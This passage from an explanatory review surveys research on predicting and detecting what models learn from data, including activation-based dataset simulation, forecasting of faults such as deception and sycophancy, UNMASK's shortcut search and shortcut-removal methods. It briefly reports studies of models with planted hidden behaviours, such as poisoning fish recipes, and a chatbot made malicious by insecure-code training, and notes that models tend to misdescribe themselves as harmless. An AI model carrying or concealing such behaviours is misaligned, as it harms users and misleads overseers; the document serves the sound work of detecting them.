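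*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares a planned product with 2,034 past incidents, using their descriptions and attributes such as the technology, setting and intended users. By default the program shows the five best matches, including failures in other industries. The 21 people who tried it considered a broader range of risks and relied more on evidence to justify their judgements. This is a change in how people reason about risk, but it is still unknown whether they would find more real faults.

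### Assumptions that nobody knows they hold

The main objection to all these procedures is that people can question only the assumptions they know they hold. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) attributes many unforeseen harms to this kind of limit. The triage team assumed that all thermometers record temperature in the same way without ever considering whether they do.

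The objection is largely right about procedures that only ask people to think harder. But a procedure can also bring in facts or ideas the team had not considered. A datasheet can lead someone to check how staff collected the data. An incident can reveal a possibility the team had missed, and so can an outsider, as people interviewed by de Souza Santos and colleagues found. A team can also test a new hypothesis without knowing what the test will find. If the triage engineers wondered whether the model was recognising the room instead of the illness, they could train another model to predict the room from the same inputs. If that model succeeded, they would know to look for a clue, even though nobody had thought of thermometers.

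Each of these methods has limits. An incident database contains only failures that people have recorded, so before 2025 nobody could have learned from one that training on insecure code could make a chatbot malicious. An outsider may share the team's assumption. Even a useful hypothesis may depend on luck, as when OpenAI included "goblin" in its check of ChatGPT's verbal tics because a researcher had happened to notice the word.

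Looking closely at the data helps only if a person can recognise the problem there. Someone could complete an accurate datasheet for the outdated bird names without suspecting their side effect. The researchers who tried to predict side effects for Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues could see the data but still usually failed to name the target behaviour.

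## Automated searches for patterns nobody listed

Unlike a human reader, a program can go through every example in a large dataset, test thousands of possible patterns and examine the model's activations. Developers can use such programs before training to predict what a model will learn from a dataset, or afterwards to find out what it has learned. If they find a shortcut, they can try to remove it.

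### Simulating the effect of a dataset

Finding an unwanted pattern is cheapest before training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, estimate what a dataset would do to a model without training the model on it. They run the model on each of the $n$ training examples, record its activations at the end of the text, and average them for each layer $l$ of the network:

$$\bar h^{(l)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)}$$

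Next they ask a test question, such as who the model's favourite leader is. While the model processes the question, they add the average to its activations $a^{(l)}$:

$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. If the model now names Ronald Reagan more often, the method predicts that training on the dataset would also make it favour Reagan.

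Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets with a hidden leaning towards pandas, the United Kingdom, Reagan or New York. People and language models had already removed every example that seemed related to the subject. Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o detected any of the leanings. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite.

| Subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
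|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close. The prediction for Reagan had the right direction, but a developer who expected 22% would have been badly unprepared for 98.4%. The prediction for New York had the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data with no hidden leaning also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so most of the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general, which the method does not simulate.

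The predictions also depend on $\alpha$. With an average taken from 32 of the Reagan examples, the predicted rate was 18.8% at $\alpha=1$ and 21.4% at $\alpha=2$, but it fell to 3.2% at $\alpha=3$ because large additions make the model produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who does not yet know the outcome may be unable to tell which value is best.

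In another test, the researchers predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on each of four harmless-looking or flawed datasets. The method correctly predicted a rise for all four. But it predicted larger rises for the two sets of ordinary instructions than for the two sets of code, and the code had the larger effect. The method may therefore be more useful as a warning than as a way to choose between datasets. It takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning and requires access to the model's activations.

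Activations can also help predict which traits will change together. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The researchers trained four models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, one value at a time, and measured how each run changed the models' behaviour on 66 values. They then tried to predict these changes from the similarity between values.

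Comparing written descriptions of the values barely predicted how training on one would affect another, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The correlation rose to 0.45 when the researchers instead compared how a model's activations differed between answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. Even a perfect measure of similarity could have reached only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect another more than the reverse. A developer can therefore learn very little about how desirable traits will interact from reading a list of them, but a moderate amount from comparing activations.

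### Forecasting named faults

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a much larger test of prediction, with over 5,000 questions. Each question is whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular fault, such as deception or excessive agreement with the user, clearly more common. To get the answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each of 16 faults.

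Leading language models did poorly when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had outdone machine-learning researchers at picking side effects from a list, was right 48.8% of the time on a balanced set of questions. In the earlier test, however, every dataset had a side effect and the model only had to say which.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into four measurements and combining them in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning scores into a probability:

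$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1r+w_2c+w_3m+w_4b)}}$$

- $r$ is how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs.
- $c$ is how consistently the data push a model towards this fault, as judged by a language model that can search the whole dataset.
- $m$ is the highest such score for any fault.
- $b$ is how often the model already shows the fault.

The researchers fitted the weights $w$ on weaker models and tested the formula on stronger models and new datasets. It reached an AUC of 0.801 and was right on 69.7% of the balanced questions. It relied mostly on $m$, which fits the evidence that a narrow flaw in the data can cause broad changes.

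At that accuracy, a developer would still get many false warnings. Only about 22% of the test cases involved a real rise in the fault. If the formula has the same error rate on cases with and without a real rise, it would flag about 39 of every 100 cases. About 15 of those would be real rises, and it would miss another 7.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of chatbot conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment for all four models they tried, with a tie on one. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage was within the margin of error. All the datasets in the study had about 1,000 examples. The forecasts cover only faults that somebody has named.

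The models in this study were worse than chance at predicting their own future behaviour, with an AUC of 0.448. Training may improve such predictions. In one set of experiments, researchers taught small models to predict how they would answer questions on one topic after fine-tuning on bad advice about another. A model with four billion weights learned to predict the harmfulness of its future answers fairly well, even for unfamiliar topics, while a model with half a billion did not. The researchers could not reproduce truly surprising side effects in models small enough for their experiments, so nobody knows whether this training would help models predict those effects, which are the ones developers most need to foresee.

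### How UNMASK tests a pattern

Developers can examine the model itself after training. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe a program that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. They tested it on models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data for this task, the word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86, presumably because people asked to write a contradiction often just negate the first sentence.

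The program works in four steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence. For each pattern it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. The program repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and runs each test on the training data. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern goes with a particular label in one part of the data and does so again in another part. This repetition and a correction for the number of tests reduce false alarms.
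3. It then looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier gives the associated label unusually often there, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The program then measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label $y$:

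$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the original example and $x'$ the edited one. Suppose the sentences are "The café opens every day" and "The café never opens on Sundays". An edit could change the second to "The café stays shut on Sundays", which is still a contradiction. If the classifier's probability of a contradiction falls from 95% to 70%, then $\Delta p$ is −25 percentage points, and the classifier was relying partly on the word "never". UNMASK reports a shortcut only if the average fall over many such edits is large enough and unlikely to be due to chance.

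The search kept ten patterns from the data. BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a later version with better pretraining, relied on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although that pairing multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. Anyone who had checked only the data would have wrongly reported it as a shortcut the models used.

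As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava searched classifiers that judge whether reviews are positive or negative. Words of praise predict a positive review, but they are also part of what makes it positive. UNMASK tested 13 such patterns and confirmed none. This control was fairly easy to pass, because an edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive will probably add another word of praise.

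The edits are also imperfect. Of the 100 the researchers checked by hand, 94 kept the right answer. When an example contained several suspicious patterns, the language model usually removed them together, so the measured effect of one pattern may include the effects of others.

### Shortcuts in sound classifiers

Researchers can find out how much a search misses by planting shortcuts and checking whether the search finds them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, did this with classifiers that recognise five kinds of sound. In one classifier's training data, every clip of applause also contained laughter.

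Their method silences short stretches of a clip to find out which ones affect the classifier's answer, and keeps the tenth that affect it most. Six audio-language models then describe the sounds in those stretches in words. Another language model summarises the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring sounds, and the method reports a sound if at least three of the six models agree on it.

The scores in the table average a classifier's accuracy on the target sound and on the other sounds.

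| Target sound | Planted sound | Score with planted sound | Score without it | What the search reported besides the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

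Four classifiers did significantly worse without the planted sound, so they had learned the shortcut. The search named three of the four sounds clearly. It described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, although a person could have identified it by listening to the clips. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the search correctly did not report one.

The search therefore raised no false alarm about a planted sound, but it did produce some odd results that a developer would have had to investigate. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, it reported a beep and an explosion. The explosion was actually a burst of clapping. The beep seems to have been music that the method had cut off abruptly, since half of the 30 clips had labels for music. The music may be a real pattern in the data that nobody had planted.

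### Asking a model what it has learned

A chatbot can sometimes describe its own behaviour, as the insecure-code model did when it rated its values. But models usually fail to report behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions, and tend to describe themselves as helpful and harmless.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a small addition to a fine-tuned model that makes it describe what it has learned. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary requests, and take the average difference as a direction $v$ that represents the new behaviour. They then train the addition on general questions, such as whether anything about the model's answers is unusual, with the loss

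$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_A\max\big(0,\ \eta-\cos(h,v)\big)+\lambda_S\max\big(0,\ \tau-\cos(h,s)\big)$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ keeps the answers fluent. The next term pushes the activations $h$ towards the behaviour while the model talks about itself. With that term alone, a model that had learned to reply in French could just reply in French instead of saying that it does, so the last term keeps the activations close to a direction $s$, which separates describing a behaviour from performing it. The remaining symbols set how strong each push is and where it stops.

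The researchers tested eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. One had learned to add poison to fish recipes while giving safe recipes for everything else. They asked each version 100 questions, repeating each question five times, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The average success rate was 66%. An earlier method, which trains a single addition on many models and applies it to new ones, averaged 39%. The earlier method succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases and on none for a model that switched to French entirely.

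The reports seem to depend on what the model has learned, not just on the data. For one model, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report before it acquired its habit of switching to French, and more than half did afterward.

However, 29% of answers described a behaviour that the model did not have, compared with 59% for the earlier method. An auditor cannot tell from a single answer whether the behaviour is real, so the answers are better used as suggestions for what to test. For example, a developer could check a report of poisoned recipes quite quickly by asking the model for recipes.

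### Removing a shortcut

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can sort the training examples into groups by label and spurious feature. With 1,000 photographs, the cow and camel collection would have 490 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand, 490 camels on sand and 10 camels on grass. Ordinary training results in the background rule because it makes only 20 mistakes, even though these are all the photographs in the two small groups. The shape rule gets 4% of every group wrong, which is 40 mistakes in total.

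Worst-group training instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $g$ is a group and $n_g$ is the group's size. The background rule's error rate is now 100% and the shape rule's is 4%, so training should favor the shape rule. In practice, the program updates the model on all groups at once and gives more weight to groups with higher losses.

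Reweighting uses fixed weights. If they make each group count equally, a photograph of a cow on sand counts 49 times as much as one of a cow on grass. The background rule then has an average error rate of 50%, and the shape rule's is still 4%.

Both methods can fail if a large network memorises the 20 unusual photographs. Its training loss in the small groups then falls to zero, but it still uses the background to classify every new animal. Developers try to prevent this by penalising large weights or stopping training early.

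Last-layer retraining changes much less of the model. The final layer of a classifier combines features that the earlier layers compute. If the network has learned to recognise shape but gives it little weight, developers can retrain only the final layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This is fast, but it cannot help if the network never learned the core feature.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns from UNMASK to form the groups automatically. A method that combines reweighting with a separate model of the shortcuts raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, to 65%, on a test of sentence pairs in which overlapping words are misleading. Last-layer retraining did not help on that test. It worked best for recognising abuse in online comments, where a group might be harmless comments that mention a particular religion. BERT's accuracy in the worst group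 rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

### Which removal methods hold up

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five removal methods under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and 98% of the images in one or both classes shared the spurious feature. That left eight training images in each small group.

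The table shows accuracies, averaged over the groups, for four of the methods on six of the nine datasets. The "sensitivity penalty" finds the direction of the spurious feature in the activations and penalises the model if moving the activations along that direction changes its answer. The "edited images" method alters each image until the model changes its answer, and an expert then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it has not, the edit must have changed something irrelevant, so the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

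| Task, with spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Worst-group training | Sensitivity penalty | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colouring, skewed in both classes) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
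| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colouring, skewed in one class) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Editing images worked best on six of the nine datasets. On one version of the cancer data, image editing did not help, and last-layer retraining worked best.

The comparison was also somewhat unequal. Bender helped to develop the method that edits images. In these experiments, a model trained on balanced data replaced the expert, so the method could use judgements that did not depend on the shortcut. Last-layer retraining works best on images the networks have not seen, but the researchers had to reuse images that the networks had mostly memorised. The retraining did much better on the follicles, with 93 images per group instead of eight.

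All the methods except editing need someone to label the spurious feature in at least some of the images, so that person must already know what the feature is. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from SpRAy, a program that produces heat maps of a model's decisions and groups similar maps. SpRAy worked well for the squares. For the smiling faces, only 20% of the images it placed in one small group belonged there, and for hair colour it produced no usable labels. Even the successful results usually required a person to draw the groups by hand on a plot. With SpRAy's labels, worst-group training on the follicles reached 73.5%, losing nearly all of its improvement.

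Editing images doesn't require group labels, but it does require an expert who can judge unusual cases correctly. Developers also need unusual images to check whether a correction has worked. In most of these datasets, each small group had only two images for choosing settings, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

A correction may not last when the model is later changed. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, distilled corrected models into smaller ones and found that the smaller models generally relied more on shortcuts than the originals did. A company that corrects a large model and releases a smaller version therefore needs to test the smaller version too.

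### Blind spots in the searches

Automated searches may miss the same patterns as people. Language models learned from what people have written, so they may mostly propose patterns that people have already described. UNMASK's results on sentence pairs do little to answer this objection. Researchers had documented the shortcuts based on negation and overlapping words years earlier, and the language model that proposed these shortcuts may have learned about them from the researchers' papers. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had shown which shortcuts each one used. That was a sensible way to check the program, but it does not show that the program can find new shortcuts.

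The search of online comments is better evidence. Without seeing any demographic labels, UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight groups that human annotators had listed. It also found three patterns unrelated to the list, including frequent use of "you". A simpler search for single predictive words found only insults. But UNMASK missed "male" and "female", which a person checking for bias would probably have tried first.

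UNMASK is also limited to patterns that a line of code can test, so it misses most differences in topic and style. A list of ten such patterns would have captured little of the publishers' house style in the fake-news collection.

Combining several language models helps only if the search keeps what a minority of them notice. In the audio study, one of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, named all four learned shortcuts by itself, including wind. But the study required three models to agree, so it discarded that model's answer and was left with "continuous sound". The rule was meant to remove invented sounds, and dropping it would have produced more false alarms. Developers face the same choice when only one of five human labellers recognises an insult.

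Programs that do not put patterns into words miss different patterns. On the photographs of faces, SpRAy grouped people by background colour instead of gender. On the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures and happened to appear in only one class. Delzer and Bender counted these as failures because they were looking for gender and colouring, but a developer with no particular pattern in mind would have wanted to know about the black bar.

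The methods that use activations can also detect a leaning in data that looks harmless to every reader, such as text that passes on a trait unrelated to its content. But someone still has to choose the test questions. Wang and colleagues could predict a preference for Reagan because they asked about leaders. Chen and colleagues suggest using their broad score, $m$, to warn of faults nobody has named, but have not tested this.

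Developers can estimate how much a search misses by planting shortcuts and counting how many it finds. A search that finds three out of four will probably do worse on patterns nobody planted, because people tend to plant patterns they can already imagine. Adding patterns that people discovered only by accident, such as the difference between scanners or a preference for goblins, would make the test harder and more realistic, provided that the language models doing the search were not trained on descriptions of them.
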